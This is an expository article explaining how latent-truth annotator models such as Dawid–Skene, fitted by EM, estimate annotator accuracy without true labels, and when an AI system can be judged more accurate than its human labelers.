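# Estimating accuracy without true labels: latent-truth annotator models and the claim that a system beats its labelers

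## Why can scoring against human labels hide a system that is better than its labelers?

A latent-truth annotator model is a statistical model for data in which several fallible sources have labeled the same things and nobody knows the right answers. It uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement to estimate how accurate each source is and which answer is probably right in each case. Much of the theory comes from medical testing, where there is often no perfect test to compare against, and people who build machine learning datasets now use the same models to combine the work of many labelers. If an AI system's answers are included alongside the human ones, the model can rank the system above the people whose labels evaluators had been using to grade it. If the system is in fact more accurate than those people, grading it against their labels can hide this.

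An *item* is one thing to label, such as an image, a sentence or a patient. An *annotator* is any source of labels, human or machine. The *system* is the AI model whose accuracy is in question, and a *labeler* is a human annotator whose labels evaluators use as the standard for scoring it. Each item has a *true label*, the correct answer, which usually nobody observes. Evaluators instead score the system against a *reference label*, which they treat as correct. They often choose it by *majority vote*, which takes the most common label from several labelers and gives each labeler equal weight.

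When every item is either positive or negative, the *prevalence* of the positive class is the share of items whose true label is positive. A *confusion matrix* is a table showing how often an annotator gives each label to items with each true label. The one below uses invented numbers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), for a test on 220 people. Suppose for now that the columns show each person's true condition.

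| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Test negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Prevalence is 51 in 220, about 23%. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that the annotator labels positive, here 44 of 51, or 86.3%. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative, here 168 of 169, or 99.4%. Accuracy is the share of all items it labels correctly, here 212 of 220, or 96.4%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that seven of the eight errors are missed cases, and a test that was negative for everybody would still be right for 77% of these people.

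### Agreement and accuracy

All of these quantities need the true label. If the columns hold reference labels instead, the same formulas measure agreement with the reference. The FDA tells manufacturers in this situation to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Poor agreement can mean that the new test is better than the old one or that it is worse, and the guidance states that no statistical method can determine which from this comparison.

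A small example shows how large the effect can be. Take a two-class task in which the reference label is right on 90% of items. A system is right on 95%, and its errors are independent of the reference's, meaning that a mistake in the reference label makes a mistake by the system neither more nor less likely. The system matches the reference when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. Its score is

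0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

The system disagrees with the reference labels on 140 of 1,000 items. It is right on 95 of those, but the evaluators count all 140 as its errors. A second system that reproduces every reference label, mistakes included, scores 100% but is right on only 90% of the items. The worse system therefore scores 14 points higher. Improving the first system could not close this gap while its errors stay independent of the label errors, because even a perfect system would score only 90%.

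The general formula appears in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with people who check a model's answers and sometimes err. Let θ be the system's accuracy, s the probability that a right answer gets marked right, and α the probability that a wrong answer gets marked right. The observed score is then

r = sθ + α(1 − θ),

and it differs from the accuracy by

r − θ = α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

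The first term on the right is credit given for wrong answers, and the second is credit missing for right ones. With s = 0.90 and α = 0.10, a system that is right on 60% of items loses only 2 percentage points to faulty labels, while one that is right on 95% loses 9. Labels that are good enough for scoring weak systems can therefore be badly misleading for strong ones. Adding more items of the same kind won't help, because the error is systematic.

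If s and α are known, rearranging the formula gives θ = (r − α)/(s − α). But s and α depend on how the labelers' mistakes overlap with the system's, as well as on how good the labelers are. Every answer from the copying system is marked right, even when it is wrong, so s and α both equal 1 and the denominator is zero. An evaluator who instead assumed s = 0.90 and α = 0.10 would calculate an accuracy of 112.5%.

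Pure copying is an extreme case, but something close to it occurs. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for mislabeled benchmark items with a method from educational testing that infers the properties of questions from the pattern of answers. One reward model (a model that rates the responses of other models) matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with contamination, where benchmark data leaks into training, or with tuning too closely to the benchmark. A classifier can also match wrong labels without either problem if it shares the labelers' bias. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, cite work by Reidsma and Carletta on labelers who overuse a category. A classifier that overuses the same category matches some of their errors, so its score often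 overstates its accuracy. When label errors are random flips, the score is usually too low.

### What happens to scores when people correct the labels

Real reference labels can be wrong about one time in ten. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers, and people have relabeled its 50,000 validation images twice. Based on the more recent relabeling, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. All 66 classifiers in one group failed on 1,892 of the images, and among those that the relabelers could decide, 61% had a wrong original label.

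Corrected labels can also reverse a ranking. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in its sentence. They had three lexicographers review 363 suspicious items, changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. They then scored each system's existing predictions against the original labels, an earlier correction and their own correction. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 scored 85.4%, 91.8% and 95.6% respectively, while SANDWiCH, a specialized system trained on human-labeled text, scored 86.6%, 86.1% and 85.2%. The same predictions put SANDWiCH 1.2 points ahead on the original labels and 10.4 points behind on the newest ones.

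These figures are close to the invented ones above, but they should be discounted because of how the items were selected. An item reached the lexicographers only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with its label, so labels could be corrected only where a correction might raise that model's score. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this and, as a check, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 9.6 points over the same span. That result makes the direction of the change believable, though its size is less certain.

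For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had faculty and graduate researchers examine physics benchmark questions that a model had apparently failed. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the experts attributed 148 of 152 such failures to faulty questions, answer keys or grading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on 116, so part of the rise may come from the change of questions.

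Reviewing mainly the disagreements can overstate accuracy, a problem medical statisticians know well. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using it to revise results, because items that the test and the standard both get wrong still count as right. In the two-class example, a flawless review of the 140 mismatches would raise the better system's score from 86% to 95.5%, half a point above its true accuracy. The copying system has no mismatches to review, so it would keep its 100%. Guo's ImageNet figures avoid this problem because the relabelers reviewed every image.

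### The agreement ceiling

Many researchers have reasoned that agreement between annotators limits a system's measured performance: if, for example, people agree with one another on only 80% of items, no system can be expected to score higher. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six explicit statements of this view from research on language processing, including one that agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". They and a professional literature search service both looked for the origin of the claim, but neither found a source that established it.

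Boguslav and Cohen did find counterexamples in six papers, which described 20 systems that had scored above the agreement between annotators. The tasks included finding events in clinical notes and detecting deception. Median agreement for these systems was 0.75 and median performance was 0.836. Boguslav and Cohen argued that this was more than noise because the two figures were strongly correlated (0.807). That argument is weaker than the counterexamples, because selecting only the systems that beat agreement would by itself produce some correlation. The papers also tended to compare different kinds of measures. For systems they mostly reported F1, which combines the share of a system's positive labels that match the standard with the share of the standard's positives that the system finds. For agreement they often reported Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the matches expected by chance and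 is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, removed that difficulty with a simulation that uses the same measure for agreement between annotators and agreement between a model and the annotators. Each item is a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each of two simulated annotators labels it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Items with a high x mostly get a positive label, and items near zero get either label with about equal probability. The annotators divide 1,000 training items between them and both label the same 100 test items. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, learns from the training labels and predicts the test labels. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and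 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The corresponding kappa values were 0.16 and about 0.35.

A kappa of 0.16 is lower than most projects would accept, so Richie and colleagues ran a second experiment under more realistic conditions. They made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for a positive label, let them use a variable hidden from the model, and added noise to the model's predictions in half the settings. The model beat the annotators in 46 of 54 settings, including one with an annotator kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a mildly important hidden variable. All eight losses involved the hidden variable, and seven also involved a noisy model. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise between the two annotators, which agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other.

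Two labelers who are each right on 80% of two-class items, with independent errors, agree with each other on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A perfect system agrees with either labeler on 80%, because only the labeler makes mistakes. The labelers' agreement with each other is therefore not an upper limit on a system's agreement with a labeler.

A related limit is real, which may explain some of the claim's appeal. Even a system that matches every correct label can score above the reference's own accuracy only by also matching wrong ones. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, applies this limit correctly. Its labels are an estimated 97.1% accurate, and a score much above that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener, and the best model scores 86.13%, well below it. The limit depends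 on the reference's accuracy, which agreement between labelers measures poorly. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman worked through a case in which two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a respectable kappa of 0.8. If people agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones, as many as 13.8% of those agreed labels could be matching guesses (at 95% confidence). Five annotators who are unanimous on 660 items can have a kappa of only about 0.64 and still leave a cleaner set, with at most 5% noise.

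The ceiling claim has persisted despite being refuted. Richie and colleagues found it in university lectures and well-cited papers, and counted only seven citations of Boguslav and Cohen's refutation by March 2022. The claim has also caused problems. One team built a new dataset of word similarities in 2015 partly because systems had reached the supposed ceiling on the older ones.

### What a system shows when it exceeds the ceiling

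The simulations do not show that a system must be more accurate than people if it agrees with them more than they agree with each other. They contain only two annotators' habits and no true labels, so they can show high agreement but not accuracy.

A system can exceed the ceiling set by human agreement because it faces an easier comparison. Suppose three labelers are each right on 80% of items, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right on 89.6%. A system that is also right on 80%, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with any one labeler on 68% of items but with the vote on about 74%. Its agreement with the vote is about 6 points higher than the agreement between two labelers, even though it is no more accurate than either of them. Something similar may explain a result in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), where four people and an automatic judge rated 168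 images. The judge's kappa against the majority of the four was 0.729, higher than that of any human pair. Against each person individually, it ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, which is within the range for human pairs and slightly above their average of 0.531. The second comparison is fairer, and it supports the modest conclusion that the judge is about as reliable as another person.

Shared habits are harder to rule out. If labelers all misunderstand the same 10% of items and also make occasional slips of their own, a system trained on their labels may learn the shared misunderstanding but avoid the slips. It will then agree with each labeler more than they agree with each other, and still be wrong on that 10% every time. A high agreement figure can't be used to tell this system from one that has really surpassed its labelers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports several language models that score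 slightly above the average human kappa of 0.801 and calls four of them "super-consistent", which is about the strongest claim the figures support. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed with an automated pipeline on 95.7% of annotations and with one another on 92.6%. That paper is similarly restrained, concluding that the pipeline operates within the range of expert judgment.

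When human labelers hardly agree with each other, beating them means very little. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models judge what had become of past research questions in astronomy. Kappa between the human readers was 0.17. Every model agreed with the expert slightly more than that, and two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. The models may have been converging on the right answers or making the same mistakes, and the agreement figures fit either explanation.

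Progress requires separating how often a system matches the unobserved true label from how often it matches the aggregated human labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes this distinction in seeking formal bounds on accuracy. The FDA is right that agreement with a single reference cannot show whether the system or the reference is better. But when several annotators label the same items, their labels also provide a rate of agreement for every pair and a count for every combination of votes. The Dawid–Skene model, the best-known latent-truth model, uses all of this information. The remaining question is whether a statistical model can recover each annotator's accuracy from the labels alone.

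## How does the Dawid–Skene model infer a label that nobody observed?

The model began as a way to handle mistakes in patient records. Doctors who record the same fact about a patient can disagree, and often nobody can check who was right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated each observer's error rates by treating the right answer as unknown and finding the error rates that would make the recorded answers most probable, an approach called maximum likelihood.

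Dawid and Skene tried the method on ratings by five anaesthetists, who each placed 45 patients in one of four categories. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times, so each patient had seven ratings. The next year, Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, published a larger study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), in which ten anaesthetists judged how fit 200 patients were for a planned operation. The researchers measured agreement with kappa and found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other. They then estimated each patient's "true" fitness category by maximum likelihood and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism.

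### The model

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has a true class and that the classes occur with certain prevalences. It also assumes that each annotator chooses a label with probabilities that depend only on the item's true class and that annotator's confusion matrix. The true class never appears in the data, so statisticians call it a *latent class*.

*Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, explains this for any number of classes. Here π(k) is the prevalence of class k, θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j labels an item of class k as l, and yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave item i. With two classes, θⱼ contains the annotator's sensitivity and specificity.

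The model also assumes *conditional independence*: once the true label is fixed, one annotator's errors say nothing about another's. The probability of a whole set of labels on an item of class k is then just the product of the separate probabilities, ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ). Since nobody knows the class, the model adds up this product over all the classes, weighting each by its prevalence. Multiplying the results for all items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the entire dataset:

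L(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π(k) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).

If an annotator skipped an item, that factor drops out.

In a task with two equally common classes, suppose a system is right on 95% of items and two labelers are each right on 70%. On one item, the system answers "positive" and both labelers answer "negative". The item may be positive, with the system right and both labelers wrong, which has probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.04275. Or it may be negative, with the system wrong and both labelers right, which has probability 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.01225. The item's factor in the likelihood is the sum, 0.055. The first possibility makes up 78% of that sum, so the item is positive with probability 0.78, even though two of the three annotators called it negative.

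That calculation used the annotators' accuracies, which in practice are also unknown. With K classes, each confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free entries, so the model had to estimate 60 error rates and three prevalences from the anaesthetists' 315 ratings. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) sets out a simpler version that gives each annotator a single accuracy and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong labels. It is called the one-coin model because each annotator behaves like one biased coin. It needs far less data, but it can't represent an annotator who overuses a particular category.

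### The EM algorithm

The calculation above gives the probability of each class for every item, but it requires the confusion matrices and prevalences, which we could estimate by counting if we knew the true labels. Since we don't, the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts by guessing the labels. It estimates the matrices and prevalences from the guesses, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps.

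The algorithm usually starts by treating each item's majority label as true. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) breaks ties at random. These labels give a first set of prevalences and confusion matrices, and the algorithm then repeats two steps.

The expectation step (E-step) computes qᵢ(k), the probability that item i belongs to class k, from the current estimates:

qᵢ(k) = π(k) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ π(m) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ).

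The maximization step (M-step) re-estimates the prevalences and confusion matrices by counting, with each item divided among the classes according to its probabilities:

π(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(k),

θⱼ(k, l) = Σᵢ qᵢ(k) · 1[yᵢⱼ = l] / Σᵢ qᵢ(k).

Here N is the number of items, and 1[yᵢⱼ = l] equals 1 if annotator j gave item i the label l and 0 otherwise. In the second formula, both sums run over the items that annotator j labeled. An item with probability 0.78 of being positive counts as 0.78 of a positive item and 0.22 of a negative one. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives the same updates for a version that treats all classes as equally common, so it does not estimate prevalences.

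If the system and two labelers in the example label 1,000 items and the counts match their expected values, all three agree on 470 items. The system disagrees with both labelers on 110, and each labeler disagrees with the other two annotators on 210. The algorithm uses only these counts. The table follows its estimates in the one-coin version with equally common classes. The last column gives the probability, based on the estimates in that row, that the system is right when both labelers disagree with it.

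| M-steps after majority vote | System's estimated accuracy | Each labeler's estimated accuracy | Probability that the system is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 72.7% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 91.3% | 71.5% | 0.62 |
| Limit | 95.0% | 70.0% | 0.78 |

Majority vote overstates the labelers' accuracy, because whenever they make the same mistake it counts them both as right and the system as wrong. But each labeler agrees with the system on 680 items and with the other labeler on only 580, and in this simple case those agreement rates are enough to determine all three accuracies. As the algorithm lowers its estimate of the labelers' accuracy, it gives their joint vote less weight, and after two rounds that vote no longer outweighs the system's.

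Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". Near the limit, each round here removes only about 3% of the remaining error, so stopping early can give a misleading answer. *Fast Dawid-Skene* stops when the estimated prevalences change by less than 0.0001 between rounds. It ignores changes in the confusion matrices because their fluctuations could end the run too soon. In this example the prevalences stay at 50% throughout, so the rule would end the run almost immediately, with the labelers' joint vote still ahead. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but checking that the accuracy estimates have also settled would be sensible.

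### Bad starting points and swapped classes

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the algorithm can settle on a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Which solution it reaches depends on where it starts.

The worst starting point gives every item the same probability for every class, even though this looks like the most neutral choice. Each class then contains an equal share of every item, so the M-step gives an annotator the same label probabilities for all classes. The labels then carry no information about the class, so the E-step returns equal probabilities again and the estimates never change. This point is a saddle, so moving the estimates off it could raise the likelihood.

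One common remedy is to run EM from many random starts and keep the best result. Another is to start by assuming that annotators are mostly right. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) started from confusion matrices with almost all the probability on correct labels, which gave consistently better likelihoods on held-out data than the best of 30 random starts. Zhang and colleagues get their starting values from the data. They divide the annotators into three groups, roughly estimate the confusion matrices from how the groups' labels vary together, and run EM from there. They proved that with enough annotators and items, even one round of EM from this start comes close to the best possible error rate.

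The names of the latent classes are also arbitrary, and no choice of starting values removes this ambiguity. Swapping the "positive" and "negative" classes, along with the matching rows of every confusion matrix, leaves the likelihood unchanged. With four classes there are 24 equivalent solutions. In the two-class example, accuracies of 5%, 30% and 30% with every inferred label reversed fit the data as well as accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%, so keeping the run with the highest likelihood doesn't settle which is right. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a post on Stan's user forum, warns that without suitable starting values the fit switches between solutions with very accurate annotators and solutions with very inaccurate ones.

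Only an assumption from outside the data can break the tie, and the usual one is that annotators are right more often than not. Starting from majority vote builds in this assumption, as do the prior probabilities in Stan's chapter, which can favor annotators who do better than chance. The assumption fails if most annotators are worse than chance. Suppose the system is right on 95% of items and each of two labelers on only 30%, perhaps because they misread the instructions and swapped the labels. The labelers then agree with each other on 58% of items, but each agrees with the system on only 32%. Starting from majority vote, EM estimates the system's accuracy at 53%, then 36%, and eventually 5%, while its estimate for each labeler ends up at 70%.

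Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, add a check that catches this case. After EM finishes, they average the estimated accuracies and swap the two classes if the average is one half or less. Here the average of 5%, 70% and 70% is about 48%, so the swap recovers the right answer. The check works only if the annotators' real average accuracy is above one half. If the system had been right on 85% of items, the real average would have been 48%, and the check would have kept the wrong solution. For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues make a comparable assumption that the average annotator in each of their three groups is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one, although individual annotators can be worse than that.

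### Overconfidence in small datasets

An estimate can also get stuck at 0 or 1. If the estimated probability that an annotator labels a class 3 item "4" is zero, then a single "4" from that annotator rules out class 3 for an item, whatever the other annotators say. The next M-step counts the item toward other classes, so the estimate stays at zero. Gao and Zhou prevent this in the one-coin model by keeping every accuracy estimate slightly away from 0 and 1. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* uses a prior that in effect adds one imaginary label to each cell of each confusion matrix.

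Such a trap could explain some odd results from the original data. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues noticed in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* (2011) that nearly all the class probabilities Dawid and Skene published were 0 or 1, although the anaesthetists often disagreed. Patient 36 had four ratings in category 3 and three in category 4, yet the published probability of category 4 was 100%. The anaesthetists used category 4 least, and patient 11 was the only one they all placed there, so there was very little evidence about how each of them rated patients who belonged in it.

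Zhao and colleagues proposed a different method, which puts patient 36 in category 3 with probability 0.73. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't show that their method is better. They average the evidence from different raters, whereas the standard model multiplies it, and averaging gives less extreme probabilities even when the raters are independent. They also drop the prevalences as redundant, although in the likelihood above the prevalences affect how often each pattern of labels should occur. They are still right about the lack of data on category 4, which no choice of algorithm can fix.

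According to Zhao and colleagues, Dawid and Skene warned that a model with so many parameters can't be expected to have the good properties it should have in theory with large samples. Zhao and colleagues ran simulations of their modified version of the method, with 100 items, four categories and six reviewers. When the reviewers were right about 80% of the time, the typical error in a reviewer's estimated accuracy for one category was around 9 percentage points. When all six were right only half the time, it was around 15 points. Errors that large could easily reverse the ranking of a system and a labeler who are close in accuracy.

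Repeated ratings can also make the model too certain. Dawid and Skene assumed that the three ratings by the same anaesthetist were independent. If an annotator with 80% accuracy gives one answer to a two-class question, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1, assuming equally common classes. If the annotator gives the same answer three times, the model calculates odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. But a doctor who has misjudged a patient once will probably misjudge the same patient again, so the second and third ratings add much less evidence than the model assumes. The same problem arises if an evaluator enters an AI system's repeated answers to each question as if they came from separate annotators.

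### How the result differs from majority vote

With two equally common classes and symmetric errors, meaning that each annotator is equally accurate on both classes, the E-step reduces to weighted voting. Let p be an annotator's accuracy. A vote for "positive" multiplies the odds that the item is positive by p/(1 − p), and a vote for "negative" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

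w = log(p/(1 − p)),

and the side with the larger total wins. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%. An annotator at 30% gets −0.85, so each of that annotator's votes is evidence for the opposite answer. The equal weights of majority vote are right only if everybody is equally accurate.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who proved that no other rule makes fewer errors when the votes are independent and the accuracies are known. This is because, for any split of the votes, either the annotators on one side are all right and those on the other are all wrong, or the reverse. The weighted vote always chooses the more probable of these two possibilities, so no rule can do better on any split.

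Because votes are weighted by accuracy, one annotator can outvote two if its odds of being right exceed the product of theirs. In the example, the system's odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the two labelers' combined odds are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44, so the system is right with probability 19/(19 + 5.44) = 0.78. If the system were right on 90% of items and each labeler on 80%, the odds would be 9 against 4 × 4 = 16. The system would then be outvoted despite being the most accurate annotator, and the probability that it was right would be only 0.36. It would need an accuracy above 16/17, or about 94%, to outvote two labelers at 80%.

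When the two labelers together outweigh the system, the model gives the same labels as majority vote. These are right on 92.8% of items, which is better than any of the three annotators alone. When the system outweighs the labelers, the model is right on 95% of items and majority vote on 88.9%, but only because the model follows the system, whose weight of 2.94 exceeds the labelers' combined 1.69. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with only two annotators, the best rule always copies the more accurate one and is right exactly as often.

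Evaluators should report the system's accuracy from its estimated confusion matrix, not its score against the inferred labels. That score treats the most probable class for each item as certain. In the example, those classes are identical to the system's own answers, so the system would score 100%. The confusion matrix gives an accuracy of 95%, because the M-step weights each answer by its probability of being correct, which is only 0.78 when both labelers disagree with the system.

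Prevalence can also change the outcome of a vote. Suppose only 5% of items are positive, which gives prior odds of 1 to 19. If the system answers "positive" and both labelers answer "negative", the probability that the system is right falls from 0.78 to about 0.16. If the answers are reversed, it rises to 0.985. An annotator's positive and negative labels also have different weights when its false-positive and false-negative rates differ. For the FDA's hypothetical test, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 146 and a negative result divides them by only about 7, but majority vote would treat the two results as equally informative.

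The inferred labels depend on the estimated accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich note that when the true accuracies are unknown, no single rule for combining labels is best for all their possible values. Gao and Zhou compare the model with majority vote in two situations, one that favors the model and one that favors majority vote.

Suppose a few annotators are always right and all the others guess at random. With 10,000 annotators, of whom 100 are experts, majority vote is wrong on about 16% of items, because the random votes can outweigh the experts'. With only 20 experts, it is wrong on about 42%. Dawid–Skene can identify the experts because they always agree with one another, and it gives the guessers almost no weight. Its error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of experts grows.

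In the second situation, items are of two types, and the model isn't told which is which. Half of the annotators are right on 80% of the common type and guess on the rare type. The other half do the reverse. Nearly all items are of the common type, so Dawid–Skene gives nearly all the weight to the annotators who are good at those, and relies on their guesses for the rare type. With 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, Gao and Zhou's bound for large datasets corresponds to at least a 30% chance that the model mislabels an eighth or more of the rare items. Majority vote does much better, because half of the annotators are 80% accurate on each type and the others' guesses mostly cancel out.

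The model goes wrong here because it assumes each annotator has one confusion matrix for all items. Models that include item difficulty partly relax this assumption. An AI system entered as an annotator could cause the same problem. If it is excellent on routine cases, which make up most of the data, it will get a high weight on every case, including unusual ones where the labelers may be better.

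## Why can agreement alone reveal how accurate each annotator is?

If many sets of accuracies fit the labels equally well, the EM algorithm's starting point determines which one it returns. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value, assuming the model is correct. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) point out in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the question of identifiability comes before any question about sample size, since no amount of data can determine a quantity that isn't identifiable.

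A rough test of whether agreement can reveal accuracy is to compare the number of independent frequencies in the data with the number of unknowns in the model. With two classes, J annotators can produce 2^J different patterns of labels on an item. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so 2^J − 1 of them are independent. The Dawid–Skene model has 2J + 1 unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each annotator, and one prevalence.

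| Annotators | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Two annotators supply too few numbers. Three supply exactly enough, which leaves nothing over for checking the model's assumptions.

### Three annotators with symmetric errors

Suppose each annotator is equally accurate on both classes, and the annotators' errors are conditionally independent. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of annotators 1 and 2. Their agreement rate is then

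a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler expression:

c₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for an annotator who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Agreement beyond chance is therefore a product with one factor for each annotator. A single agreement rate can't separate the two factors, but a third annotator adds two more products, c₁₃ and c₂₃. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything except annotator 1's own factor, which appears twice:

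2p₁ − 1 = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃).

Suppose two labelers agree with each other on 68% of items and a system agrees with each of them on 77%. Then c is 0.36 between the labelers and 0.54 between the system and each labeler. For the system, the formula gives √(0.54 × 0.54/0.36) = 0.9, an accuracy of 95%. For each labeler, it gives √(0.54 × 0.36/0.54) = 0.6, an accuracy of 80%. The calculation estimates that the system is 15 points more accurate than either labeler, without using any true labels.

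With only the system and one labeler, we could infer much less from their 77% agreement. It is consistent with accuracies of 95% for the system and 80% for the labeler, the reverse, about 87% for both, or 100% for the system and 77% for the labeler.

Claims that a system is more accurate than its labelers rely on this inference. Dividing c₁₃ by c₂₃ gives (2p₁ − 1)/(2p₂ − 1), so annotator 1 ranks above annotator 2 if annotator 3 agrees with 1 more often than with 2. Here each labeler agrees with the system more often (77%) than with the other labeler (68%), so the model ranks the system above both. The same rates could also come from a much less accurate system that shares the labelers' mistakes, but the model excludes this possibility by assuming conditional independence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains, for panels of language models, that without this assumption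 the labels generally narrow the accuracies only to a range.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, extend the formula to any number of annotators. To estimate one annotator's accuracy, they use the pair of other annotators whose labels are most strongly correlated. They prove that the accuracies are identifiable if at least three annotators do better or worse than guessing and the average accuracy is above one half. If annotator 3 only guesses, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The condition on the average determines the sign of the square root, which excludes the solution with the classes swapped.

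The labelers' agreement with each other is in the denominator, so small errors in it can noticeably change the system's estimated accuracy. If they agreed on 70% of items instead of 68%, the estimate would fall to 92.7%. At 65% it would rise to 99.3%, and at 64% to an impossible 101%. An estimate above 100% is a sign that chance or a false assumption has distorted the agreement rates, but the assumptions can also be false when the estimate is below 100%.

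### When the two kinds of error differ

Most annotators are better at one class than the other, so agreement rates alone aren't enough. The general solution also uses how often each annotator answers "positive". Let m₁ be annotator 1's share of positive labels, π the prevalence of positives, and d₁ annotator 1's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Like 2p − 1, d is 0 for an annotator who guesses at random and 1 for a perfect annotator.

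On truly positive items, annotator 1's rate of positive labels is above m₁ by (1 − π)d₁. On truly negative items it is below m₁ by πd₁. The covariance s₁₂ is the share of items that annotators 1 and 2 both label positive, minus m₁m₂. Averaging the product of their deviations over the two classes gives

s₁₂ = π(1 − π)²d₁d₂ + (1 − π)π²d₁d₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) showed that this is enough to rank annotators even if the prevalence is unknown. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for every pair, so ratios of covariances give ratios of the d values. The ranking is by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which can differ from the ranking by ordinary accuracy. Suppose 5% of items are positive. An annotator with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90% and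 labels 90% of items correctly. An annotator with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a balanced accuracy of only 74.5% but labels 96.6% of items correctly.

Finding the error rates themselves requires the prevalence, which comes from all three annotators together. Let t be the average product of their three deviations from m₁, m₂ and m₃. The same averaging gives

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃.

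Dividing t by the square root of the three covariances multiplied together cancels the d values, if all three annotators are better than chance:

V = t/√(s₁₂s₁₃s₂₃) = (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)).

Squaring both sides gives V² = 1/(π(1 − π)) − 4, and so

π = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)).

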